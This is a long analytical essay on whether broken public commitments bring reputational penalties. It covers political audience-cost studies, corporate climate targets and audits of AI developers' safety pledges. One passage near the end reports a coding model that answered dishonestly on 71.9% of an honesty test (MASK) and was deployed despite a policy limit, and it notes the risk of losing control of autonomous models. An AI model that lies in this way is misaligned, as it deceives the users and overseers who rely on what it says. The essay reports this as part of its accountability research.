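In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, Nomikos (2019) reports experiments with Nicholas Sambanis in which perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. When they told respondents that the president's advisers expected a military intervention to succeed, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out, so the measured penalty for backing down shrank.

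Nomikos and Sambanis also ran a placebo test, in which Americans judged a foreign leader who backed down. If Americans punish broken threats because they fear for their own country's reputation, they should not have cared, but they disapproved anyway. Nomikos takes this as evidence that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians, and that the questions bring out this dislike whatever the subject. That counts against a theory based on national honour. For AI promises it is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that people object to broken promises even when they have nothing personally at stake, although respondents gave up nothing by disapproving in a survey.

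Other evidence suggests that inconsistency matters more. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% of Tomz's respondents based their disapproval on the president's "saying one thing and doing another". Excluding those who thought the president had misread the situation lowers the figure to 61%.

Incompetence and inconsistency are also hard to separate, because a broken promise can itself be a sign of incompetence. A developer that promises safeguards within a year and doesn't deliver them shows that it plans badly, which it would not have shown if it had promised nothing. That part of the penalty depends on the promise, so it can help to bind the company. But if people judge competence only by outcomes, the promise adds little to the penalty. A company that skipped its tests would look competent if its product became popular, and if the product caused a disaster, the company would be in serious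 trouble whether or not it had promised to test it.

### Whether it matters who breaks the promise

Most of these experiments feature an unnamed president, so they cannot show whether the public punishes some people more than others for the same breach. Evers and colleagues tested this during the presidential transition of 2016. They varied whether the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "The President", and they compared Republicans with Democrats. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, and the public applied much the same standard to each leader. If that result carried over to companies, a developer with a poor reputation would lose about as much by breaking a promise as a developer with a good one. But Trump had not yet taken office, so respondents had no record of his threats as president.

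In experiments on gender stereotypes published in 2020, Joshua Schwartz and Christopher Blair found that respondents punished female leaders more severely than male leaders for backing down after a threat.

Tomz asked the members of Parliament he interviewed whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. The democrat was chosen by 46% and the dictator by 32%, while 22% saw no difference. Some of those who chose the dictator said that dictators depend on a strongman image, which a retreat would damage, and that they have nobody else to blame. By the same reasoning, a developer that has built its brand on safety may depend on its image as much as a strongman does, and a founder who personally made the promise will find it hard to blame anyone else. Tomz did not test whether the politicians' opinions about voters and rivals were right.

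Kertzer and Brutger found that the penalty also varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Nomikos, citing their work, reports that liberals are less likely than conservatives to care about inconsistency. Two developers who break identical promises could therefore face different penalties simply because they sell to different people.

### Policy views and outside criticism

People with strong opinions about a policy may care little whether it breaks a promise. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin tested how Americans react when a leader's trade policy breaks an international agreement. The broken agreement mattered mainly to respondents without strong views on trade. It did little to change the minds of those with strong views, who judged the policy itself.

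The public may divide over AI in a similar way. People who are very worried about AI would condemn any company's untested release, and people who want faster progress might welcome it. If so, the penalty for inconsistency has to come from people in the middle, who are probably the least likely to hear that a company has broken its safety policy.

Criticism from outsiders can draw attention to a breach. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied the effects of such criticism in 2022 with survey experiments on the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty under which each country sets its own target and relies largely on social pressure to hold the others to theirs. Frontier safety policies have much the same structure. Criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying with the agreement. The effect was larger when the United States had partly complied than when it had done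 nothing, although a partial complier could weaken the effect by defending its record. Democrats were more receptive to the criticism than Republicans.

The difference between partial compliance and none matters for judging whether unequal penalties are harmful. If critics of AI companies have the same experience, they will have more influence over a developer that keeps half of its promises than over one that ignores them all. That could push the better developer to do more, but it could also teach its rivals that partial effort only attracts criticism.

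### Experiments on companies

Marketing researchers have studied broken promises under the name of corporate hypocrisy. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz gave people conflicting information about a company's statements on social responsibility and its conduct. People saw the company as more hypocritical when the statement came before the bad conduct than when it came afterwards. Broken promises follow this more damaging order, because a promise always comes before its breach. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz concluded that such statements can be counterproductive for the company, which supports the view that fear of a penalty discourages promises.

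Psychologists have more closely compared hypocrites with people who do the same thing without preaching about it, although they studied individuals, not firms. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely signals that they don't engage in it. Respondents did not take a negative view of "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour but admit to it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not improve respondents' view of a hypocrite.

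This suggests that audiences are likely to judge an open revision less harshly than a quiet lapse discovered later. The parallel is imperfect because an honest hypocrite never gains a false reputation, whereas a developer that announces it is weakening its policy may already have spent years gaining recruits and goodwill through the old one.

Evidence is mixed on whether a good reputation makes the penalty heavier or lighter. In *When Good Brands Do Bad* (2004), Jennifer Aaker, Susan Fournier and Adam Brasel set up an online photography service and gave it either a sincere or an exciting brand personality. Some customers then learned that the service had lost their photos. This damaged their relationship with the sincere brand, while relationships with the exciting brand showed signs of improving. The lost photos were a service failure, not a broken public pledge, but the result fits the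 idea that people penalize a company more for a lapse if it has presented itself as trustworthy.

By contrast, Jill Klein and Niraj Dawar reported in 2004 that people in their experiments blamed a company less for a harmful product if the company had a good record of social responsibility than if it had a bad one. The two findings could both hold if a good record protects a company when it is unclear who was at fault, but protects it less when the company has plainly let people down. A developer that announces it is dropping a promise leaves little doubt about who made the decision, but it can still ask people to trust its motives.

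No published experiment seems to test how people react when an AI developer breaks a safety promise. A good one would need to compare at least three versions of the same story, in which a developer promises a test and runs it, promises the test and skips it, or skips it without having promised anything. Researchers could then vary whether the developer had a reputation for safety, and whether it announced the change or was caught.

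Polls give a rough baseline for public trust. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, more than half of American adults and more than half of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that about three in ten Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, up from about two in ten in 2023. These questions cover business in general and mention no particular promise. But low trust may limit the reputational penalty for a broken promise, because people who never expected a company to keep its word learn little when it doesn't.

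### From disapproval to lost business

Every participant in an experiment reads about the breach, interested or not, but most customers of an AI company will never hear that it has changed its safety policy. Suppose a developer has a million subscribers, one in ten of them hears about a broken promise, and disapproval in that group rises by the 16 points that Tomz measured for a president. If a quarter of those 16,000 newly dissatisfied customers cancel, the company loses 4,000 subscribers, or 0.4% of the total. Every figure except the 16 points is invented, but the example shows that a penalty that looks large in a survey can have a very small effect on a company's revenue.

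Attitudes are only weakly linked to action, even when people say they intend to act. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. Disapproval is further from action than intention is, since a person can disapprove of a company without intending to leave it. Political scientists have a similar dispute over whether voters punish presidents for empty threats. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, for example, doubt that voters do so much in real crises.

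Employees are more like the attentive respondents because they are likely to hear about a breach. But the respondents could express disapproval without risking a salary or shares in the company.

Surveys could also underestimate the penalty. A respondent reads a few neutral sentences and answers immediately, while a real breach may bring weeks of press coverage, public criticism from former staff and advertisements from competitors. A small group's reaction can also matter a great deal if the group includes a government department with a large contract or a dozen researchers whom the company cannot easily replace.

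## Records of broken commitments in politics and other industries

Historical records cover real leaders and companies that broke their word in front of audiences with other concerns. These records show much less punishment than the experiments suggest. However, because of the selection problem, the recorded breaches may be the ones that carried the smallest penalties.

### Empty threats since 1945

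Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the international crises since 1945 for cases in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They looked closely at the crises where audience costs should have been easiest to find, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They found no clear case of a public that opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not carrying out the threat. Such a case would have been the best evidence of audience costs, because a public that got the policy it wanted could only have been angry about the broken word.

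After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its forces back and let British and French troops in. When Egypt refused, the two countries bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but they withdrew after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit.

Before the crisis peaked, 49% of Britons opposed giving Egypt such an ultimatum and 34% supported it. When the bombing began, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% thought it was right. Yet a few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned two months later, mainly because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Many voters had disliked the threat and were glad when he abandoned it. Customers may feel the same way if an AI developer drops a promise that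 was delaying a product they wanted.

The American public did punish Jimmy Carter during the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979 when Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Carter's approval rating at first rose from 32% to 61%. But by January 1980, 58% of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action, and he did not threaten military force to free the hostages until April. A rescue attempt failed that month, and his ratings kept falling. Snyder and Borghard attribute the punishment to Carter's policy, since the public had turned against it before he made the threat. They found no direct complaints that his actions fell short of his threats, but pollsters never asked that exact question.

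Their best evidence that a leader feared an audience cost comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, John F. Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. Six weeks later, after learning that the missiles were there, he told his advisers he should have said the United States didn't care. Because he had said it would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the warning had promised action without specifying what kind, so a naval blockade could satisfy it. In any case, 70% of Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba before they knew about the missiles.

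Snyder and Borghard conclude that audience costs appear mainly when the public already wants a tough policy and has pushed the leader into making the threat. In those cases, it is hard to tell whether people are angry about the broken threat or about not getting the policy they wanted. The same problem would arise with employees who joined an AI developer because they cared about safety. They would be angry if the developer dropped a safety measure, even if it had never promised the measure.

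Snyder and Borghard studied only threats that leaders made in the middle of a crisis, whereas companies make safety promises well in advance. The Vietnam War is a closer comparison, because American presidents spoke for years about their commitment to South Vietnam. McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues discuss two of these presidents in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (2014). The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy did not feel bound by his strong rhetoric. Bronwyn Lewis argues that Richard Nixon, despite similar rhetoric, wanted only a decent interval before South Vietnam collapsed. Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on both essays, was only "half convinced" that either president was ready to accept defeat. Kennedy died before he could abandon the commitment, so his case is evidence of how free he felt but not of how voters would have reacted.

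### Vague threats and the selection problem

Leaders rarely fail to carry out clear threats, partly because they rarely make them. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a leader used a threat to create a commitment that did not already exist. Leaders were far more likely to warn of "grave consequences" than to name a military response. If they later wanted to back down, they could say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott had fulfilled the threat.

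In a 2012 article, Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions about earlier crises. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* explain that he studied great-power confrontations, from 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis, that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands and that their opponents pay little attention when they do.

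Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid clear commitments because they don't want the public to constrain them, then breaking a clear commitment must bring a penalty, and opponents have good reason to pay attention. On this view, vague threats are a sign that leaders take audience costs seriously.

Slantchev also found a case in Trachtenberg's own evidence in which a government was hurt politically. In 1911, during a dispute with France over Morocco, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling at home. Germany then accepted a settlement that many Germans considered humiliating, and its government suffered serious political damage. Snyder and Borghard's objection to other cases applies here too, since German nationalists might have been just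 as angry about the settlement if Kiderlen-Wächter had made no threats.

Defenders of the theory can also appeal to the selection problem. If an audience cost makes a threat believable, the opponent gives in and nobody observes the cost. Snyder and Borghard reply that a threat can bind a leader only if backing down risks punishment, so punishment should occur at least occasionally. They add that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, which allows researchers to see what happens next.

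The second answer is only partly convincing. Eden's case shows that a leader can abandon a clear ultimatum without losing much support, but leaders whose voters strongly supported an ultimatum may have carried it out for that reason, so we can't observe how those voters would have reacted if they had backed down. Because of this selection problem, we can't conclude that audience costs are always small. The problem isn't evidence that they are large, though, since punishments would also be rare if audiences didn't care.

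Slantchev's reply only partly reassures those who want AI developers to make firm safety promises. If developers respond to the penalty as these leaders did, by using vague wording, that vagueness is a sign that audience costs are real, but it also prevents those costs from binding anyone.

### Whether more accountable governments make more effective threats

Researchers can check whether threats work better when they come from leaders whom voters can remove, instead of looking for leaders who were punished. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the data sets scholars had used to test this contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. They repeated the test with a new data set of threats meant to force another state to do something, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

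This is a serious problem for the claim that accountability gives democracies an advantage, but a weaker objection to audience costs in general. The test treats every democracy as having high audience costs, but Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated that democracies with long-standing rivals had costs roughly similar to those of autocracies with legal rules for removing their leaders, such as China. A free press could raise a country's audience costs considerably.

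Potter and Baum used 35 years of data on military disputes and found that voters learn about foreign policy blunders only when a country has both widespread, effective media and a strong opposition. If either is missing, leaders can abandon their threats with little fear of punishment.

AI developers face no direct equivalent of an opposition party, which has a permanent interest in publicising the government's failures. Rival companies have a similar interest, but they may hesitate to draw attention to a broken safety promise if they have broken one themselves or never made one. Much of the task of publicising broken promises therefore falls to journalists, campaign groups and former employees.

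### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble AI safety commitments more closely than military threats do. Companies set them voluntarily and in public, and meeting them can be expensive. The targets also have deadlines, so a researcher can collect every target that ended in a particular year, including those that nobody noticed.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The companies' direct emissions came to about 5% of annual global emissions. Jiang and colleagues took the targets from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures, and kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered most of the relevant emissions. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped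 reporting on it before the results were due.

| What happened to the target | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Some companies that stopped reporting their target had replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. But among the disappeared companies whose emissions could be checked against a fixed target, 63.2% would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320 disappeared companies, about 200 would have missed their targets, in addition to the 88 companies that reported a failure. The overall failure rate would then be about 28%, and most of the failures would have gone unreported. The pandemic doesn't explain why these companies stopped reporting, because only 15% of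 them stopped in 2020.

Even among the companies that reported a failure to CDP, most did not acknowledge it in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. Just 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the others, a reader would have had to compare the target with the company's actual emissions.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. They checked whether share prices or trading volumes moved unusually over the three days around the release of each kind of information: the CDP data, the companies' own reports and any press coverage. They also compared companies that failed with companies that succeeded, before and after the results came out, on three measures:

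- the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, for American companies only
- the tone of media coverage of the company's environmental record
- environmental scores from two rating agencies, MSCI and Asset4

The main tests showed no statistically significant penalty on any of these measures. Earlier reactions by investors, when companies first fell behind, did not explain the lack of a penalty, and neither did leniency toward companies that had aimed high or suffered during the pandemic. The only penalty was that companies that missed an unambitious target received lower environmental scores from MSCI than companies that succeeded.

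Announcing a target, by contrast, did benefit companies. The press covered the announcement for 89 companies but the outcome for only 51. After the announcements, the long-term tone of the companies' media coverage improved and both rating agencies gave them higher environmental scores. Share prices did not react significantly. The benefit was therefore mostly to the companies' image, and they kept it whether or not they met the target.

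Jiang and colleagues found some sign that a lack of accountability encourages insincere promises, since companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance. They suggest that these companies may have noticed that nobody was being held accountable. But the most committed companies probably set targets first anyway, so the later ones might have looked worse even if every failure had been punished.

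Only 88 companies failed to meet their targets, so the tests could have missed a small penalty. CDP's data are also self-reported, and companies choose whether to set targets. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues measured the reactions of investors, journalists and rating agencies, but not customers or employees, who may matter more to an AI developer.

Other kinds of missed target do bring penalties. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which companies that missed their earnings targets got bad press and saw their share prices fall, while their chief executives lost bonuses and sometimes their jobs. Investors care directly about earnings, and companies announce them on known dates under common accounting rules, so a miss is easy to see. Environmental targets, whose results may have to be found in a sustainability report, lack most of these features, as do most AI safety promises.

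The comparison with AI is also imperfect because a thousand companies with obscure targets compete for the attention of a few environmental reporters, whereas many journalists follow a handful of leading AI developers. A leading developer could hardly abandon a famous promise unnoticed, but it could let a minor one lapse, such as a promise to publish a particular test result, and expect about as little attention as most of these companies received.

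### The companies that made headlines

The press reported the failures of only three companies: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three were among the 16 that had explicitly admitted in their sustainability reports that they missed their targets.

The articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the missed targets in their headlines. Jiang and colleagues measured how each company's share price moved from the day before the article to ten days after it, relative to the movement expected from the wider market. By this measure, Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8% and FedEx by 4.2%. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year.

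Two falls of this size prove very little. If a company's share price typically moves by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, it will move by about 5% over 12 days through chance alone. Either company could also have had other bad news in that time. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction over a shorter, three-day period when they looked at all the press coverage of achieved and missed targets together.

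The cases do show how a company comes to be exposed. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that are honest about their failures more than those that hide them. FedEx's admission also had some value to others. The company explained that it had struggled partly because sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, which prompted several articles about the problem. If AI developers expect to be punished for such admissions, they may stop explaining why a safety measure was harder than they thought, and other developers will lose the chance to learn from it.

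### Whether a good reputation protects a company

The experiments in the previous section gave mixed results on whether people judge a trusted company more harshly or more leniently. Studies of real companies are also mixed.

In *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999. They found that carmakers with a better reputation for quality lost more market share after recalling defective cars. Buyers had expected more of them, so a defect was a bigger surprise than one from a carmaker already considered unreliable.

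Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen found the opposite pattern among investors in a 2009 study of share prices after 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies. Shares lost less value when the company had a record of social responsibility. Only good works aimed at society at large had this effect, not good treatment of customers, suppliers and other business partners. Generosity towards strangers probably makes a company look well-meaning, so investors are more willing to believe that it made an honest mistake.

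The experiments could conflict because a good record helps a company only while it is unclear who was at fault. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King's *Order in the Court* (2018), a study of more than 500 employment discrimination lawsuits, supports this idea. Prestigious companies were less likely to be found liable, but those found liable were punished more heavily.

The same distinction may explain the other two studies, because a car defect is harder to dispute than the allegations in a newly filed lawsuit. If AI promises work the same way, a developer with a strong reputation for safety would get the benefit of the doubt over a vague commitment but would suffer more than its rivals for breaking a precise one. That would give it a stronger reason than its rivals to keep its commitments vague. This is an extrapolation from studies of defects and discrimination, none of which measured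 the penalty for breaking a public promise.

A good reputation also affects how closely outsiders watch a company. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell found that activists were more likely to target companies with good reputations, including those that had publicised their social responsibility. A campaign against an admired company attracts more press, and the company has more reason to give in. An admired company may therefore be more likely to face criticism than a rival that behaves worse, regardless of how severely critics judge it.

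American retailers' retreat from diversity programmes shows how hard it is to measure such differences in the market. Walmart scaled back its programmes in November 2024, and Target did so in January 2025. Target had been the more prominent supporter of diversity, and activists called for boycotts. Costco kept its programmes. For the quarter ending in spring 2025, the companies reported that comparable sales (which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops) fell by 3.8% at Target but rose by 4.5% at Walmart's American stores and by 5.7% at Costco.

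Walmart made a similar retreat and continued to grow, so Target's stronger reputation may have brought it a heavier penalty. The difference may also reflect what the companies sell, since Target sells more clothing and household goods that shoppers can postpone buying, while Walmart earns much more from groceries. Target's sales were already roughly flat in 2024. Brian Cornell, its chief executive at the time, attributed the decline to several causes, including the reaction to the diversity changes, tariffs and weak consumer confidence, and said the company couldn't reliably separate their effects.

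Even if the boycott caused much of the fall, the sales figures don't separate the inconsistency cost from the policy cost. Some shoppers may have left because Target abandoned a commitment, and others because they supported diversity programmes and would have avoided any retailer without them. The second group would presumably have avoided Walmart too, but many may never have shopped there.

### Companies that stop talking about their goals

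If talking about good conduct attracts criticism, a company can talk less. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled this choice in *Greenwash* (2011). In their model, a company can disclose everything it knows about its environmental record, only the good news, or nothing. An activist group may investigate and punish a company that has disclosed good news while withholding bad news.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two companies each have one environmental success and one failure to report. The public thinks well of the first company, so it would gain 2 points of goodwill by announcing its success and lose 10 by admitting its failure. The public expects little of the second company, so it would gain 10 points by announcing its success and lose 2 by admitting its failure. If either company reports only its success, it can expect to lose 5 points because activists may expose it.

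| What the company discloses | Well-regarded company | Poorly regarded company |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success, with no activists | +2 | +10 |
| Only the success, with activists watching | −3 | +5 |
| Both the success and the failure | −8 | +8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Without activists, both companies report only their successes. When activists are watching and may punish them, the poorly regarded company does best by disclosing everything, while the well-regarded one does best by saying nothing.

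Silence is safe in Lyon and Maxwell's model because companies don't always know their own environmental impact, so the public can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something. Silence would be less attractive if the public took it as a sign of guilt. An AI developer that has never measured whether its model could help someone build a weapon can truthfully say that it doesn't know. A developer that is known to run such tests and stops publishing the results would have more trouble explaining its silence.

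Some evidence suggests that companies do keep quiet about their targets. In 2022, the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies with staff responsible for sustainability. Roughly a quarter of those that had set emissions targets in line with climate science did not plan to publicise them, a practice campaigners call "greenhushing". South Pole has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on climate strategy, and a survey of what companies intend to say does not prove why they keep quiet. They might fear accusations of greenwashing, but they might also fear politicians and customers who think they do too much about climate change.

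Emissions records show a similar pattern. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing were less likely to achieve their targets, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. They suggest that these companies may have faced more pressure, making it less damaging to drop a target than to be seen missing it, or that companies elsewhere may have exaggerated their success.

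But scrutiny doesn't always make companies go quiet about their targets. Targets were less likely to disappear among companies whose emissions received more press coverage, and both failures and disappearances were less common in countries with greater press freedom. Perhaps it is harder to drop a target quietly when reporters are already writing about it. These are simple comparisons between groups, though, and companies with more coverage and countries with a freer press differ from others in many other ways.

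*Going Private* (Baum, 2004) argues that American presidents often handle crises with modest stakes out of the public eye, even though a public commitment could make them more credible to an opponent.

A company that keeps its emissions goal private can still cut its emissions, and those cuts do just as much for the climate as publicized ones. But it puts no pressure on competitors to match it, and it can drop the goal without explanation. The same would be true of an AI developer that followed a strict safety policy in secret, and its own employees might be the only people able to notice if it stopped.

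## Audits of whether AI developers kept their promises

Jiang and colleagues could count missed climate targets because one organisation had collected companies' targets and each had an end date. Nobody keeps a similar register of AI safety promises, so auditors have to work out what each company promised before they can check whether it delivered. Most of their evidence comes from the companies themselves.

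### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic audit is Wang and colleagues' study of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Three of its 30 yes-or-no indicators cover the promise to protect model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model). The indicators are whether the company describes how it secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

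Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and otherwise earned nothing. The researchers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it signed a year after the first group and had only five months before the cut-off.

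Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none earned all three points. They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met that promise automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

The score covers only the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest even though it reportedly failed to keep a separate pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team.

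The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

### What public documents can prove

Companies in this study earned a point by publishing a statement that satisfied the researchers, who did not check whether it was true. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

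A zero is even harder to interpret, because a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't describe its precautions also scores zero. It may have stayed silent because details could help a thief. So the 17% average measures how much companies disclosed about security, and their actual security could be much better or worse. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves much.

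Public documents can prove a breach in two situations. A company may fail to publish something by the date it promised, or its later reports about its own models may show that it broke a precise rule it had published. Nearly all the documented breaches by AI developers are of these two kinds, but breaches of other promises may go undetected. Breaking a promise about internal security, for example, would probably leave no public trace.

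### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes a broader approach. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against the risks of advanced AI, says it publishes the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used news reports and a survey of the companies as well as published policies, with a cut-off of 3 June.

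The experts graded each company's safety practices, whether or not the company had promised them. A company that promised very little could therefore keep every promise and still get a failing grade.

The table compares the July 2026 results with those of the two previous editions, including the July 2025 scores in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). On this scale an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The last two columns show whether each company answered the 2026 survey and whether it kept the 2024 Seoul summit promise to publish a safety framework.

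| Company | July 2025 score | December 2025 grade | July 2026 grade and score | Answered the survey? | Seoul promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | C (2.01) | Yes | Published |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | D | D− (0.88) | Yes | Signed, not published |
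| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) | No | Did not sign |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | F (0.65) | No | Published late |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | F (0.47) | No | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | No | Signed, not published |

Small changes in score mean little, because the indicators changed somewhat between editions. The clearest change is in xAI's score, which roughly halved in a year. But the reviewers had many complaints about xAI, including reports that people used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. They would presumably have marked the company down for that whatever it had promised, so much of the fall is probably a penalty for xAI's conduct itself rather than for breaking promises.

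One of the main findings of the Future of Life Institute's Index was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios reported the finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Index's panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

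Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but its score that July was almost the same as a year earlier. It still received the highest grade of any company for its safety framework, a B−, and its weakened policy was still more detailed than any other company's. A customer who looked only at the grades would not know that Anthropic had gone back on a promise.

### The Seoul deadline

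The Seoul promise is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline. The companies that signed in May 2024 agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, built a tracker and found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. The group gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic some credit because their policies addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

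More companies have published frameworks since then. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes less prominent developers such as Magic, NAVER and G42. But by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework, a clear but quiet breach of their commitment.

Comparing Mistral and Z.ai with DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also gives a rough test of whether the Index's reviewers penalized companies for breaking a promise. None of the four has published a framework, but only Mistral and Z.ai signed at Seoul. If the reviewers had penalized the broken promise, those two should have received lower grades for their safety frameworks than the other two. But Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D−.

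The Future of Life Institute reports that companies without a framework gained a little credit for signing commitments. The test is crude, because the reviewers also gave Z.ai and Alibaba credit for having safety teams, and the three Chinese companies had signed a separate Chinese pledge. But there is no sign that Mistral or Z.ai would have received a better grade if it had made no promise.

### Breaches at xAI, Google and OpenAI

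*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, describes several cases in which companies published a policy and then appeared to break it.

xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft consisting largely of placeholders. It had said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that date too, as TechCrunch reported in May 2025 after the Midas Project had pointed it out. The fuller policy came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

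That policy barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether AI models say things they "know" to be false. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger risk when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

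xAI neither changed its rule nor announced an exception before the release, so this was closer to a quiet lapse than an open revision. But it was visible to anyone who compared the policy with xAI's published test results.

In its best-known lapse, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. Journalists noticed the omission within days, and Google said it considered the release experimental. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short model card, which critics said left out important details. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

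A second case at Google is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run further tests and that they showed the model was safe.

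A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor. But Google may have tested the model properly without publishing the results.

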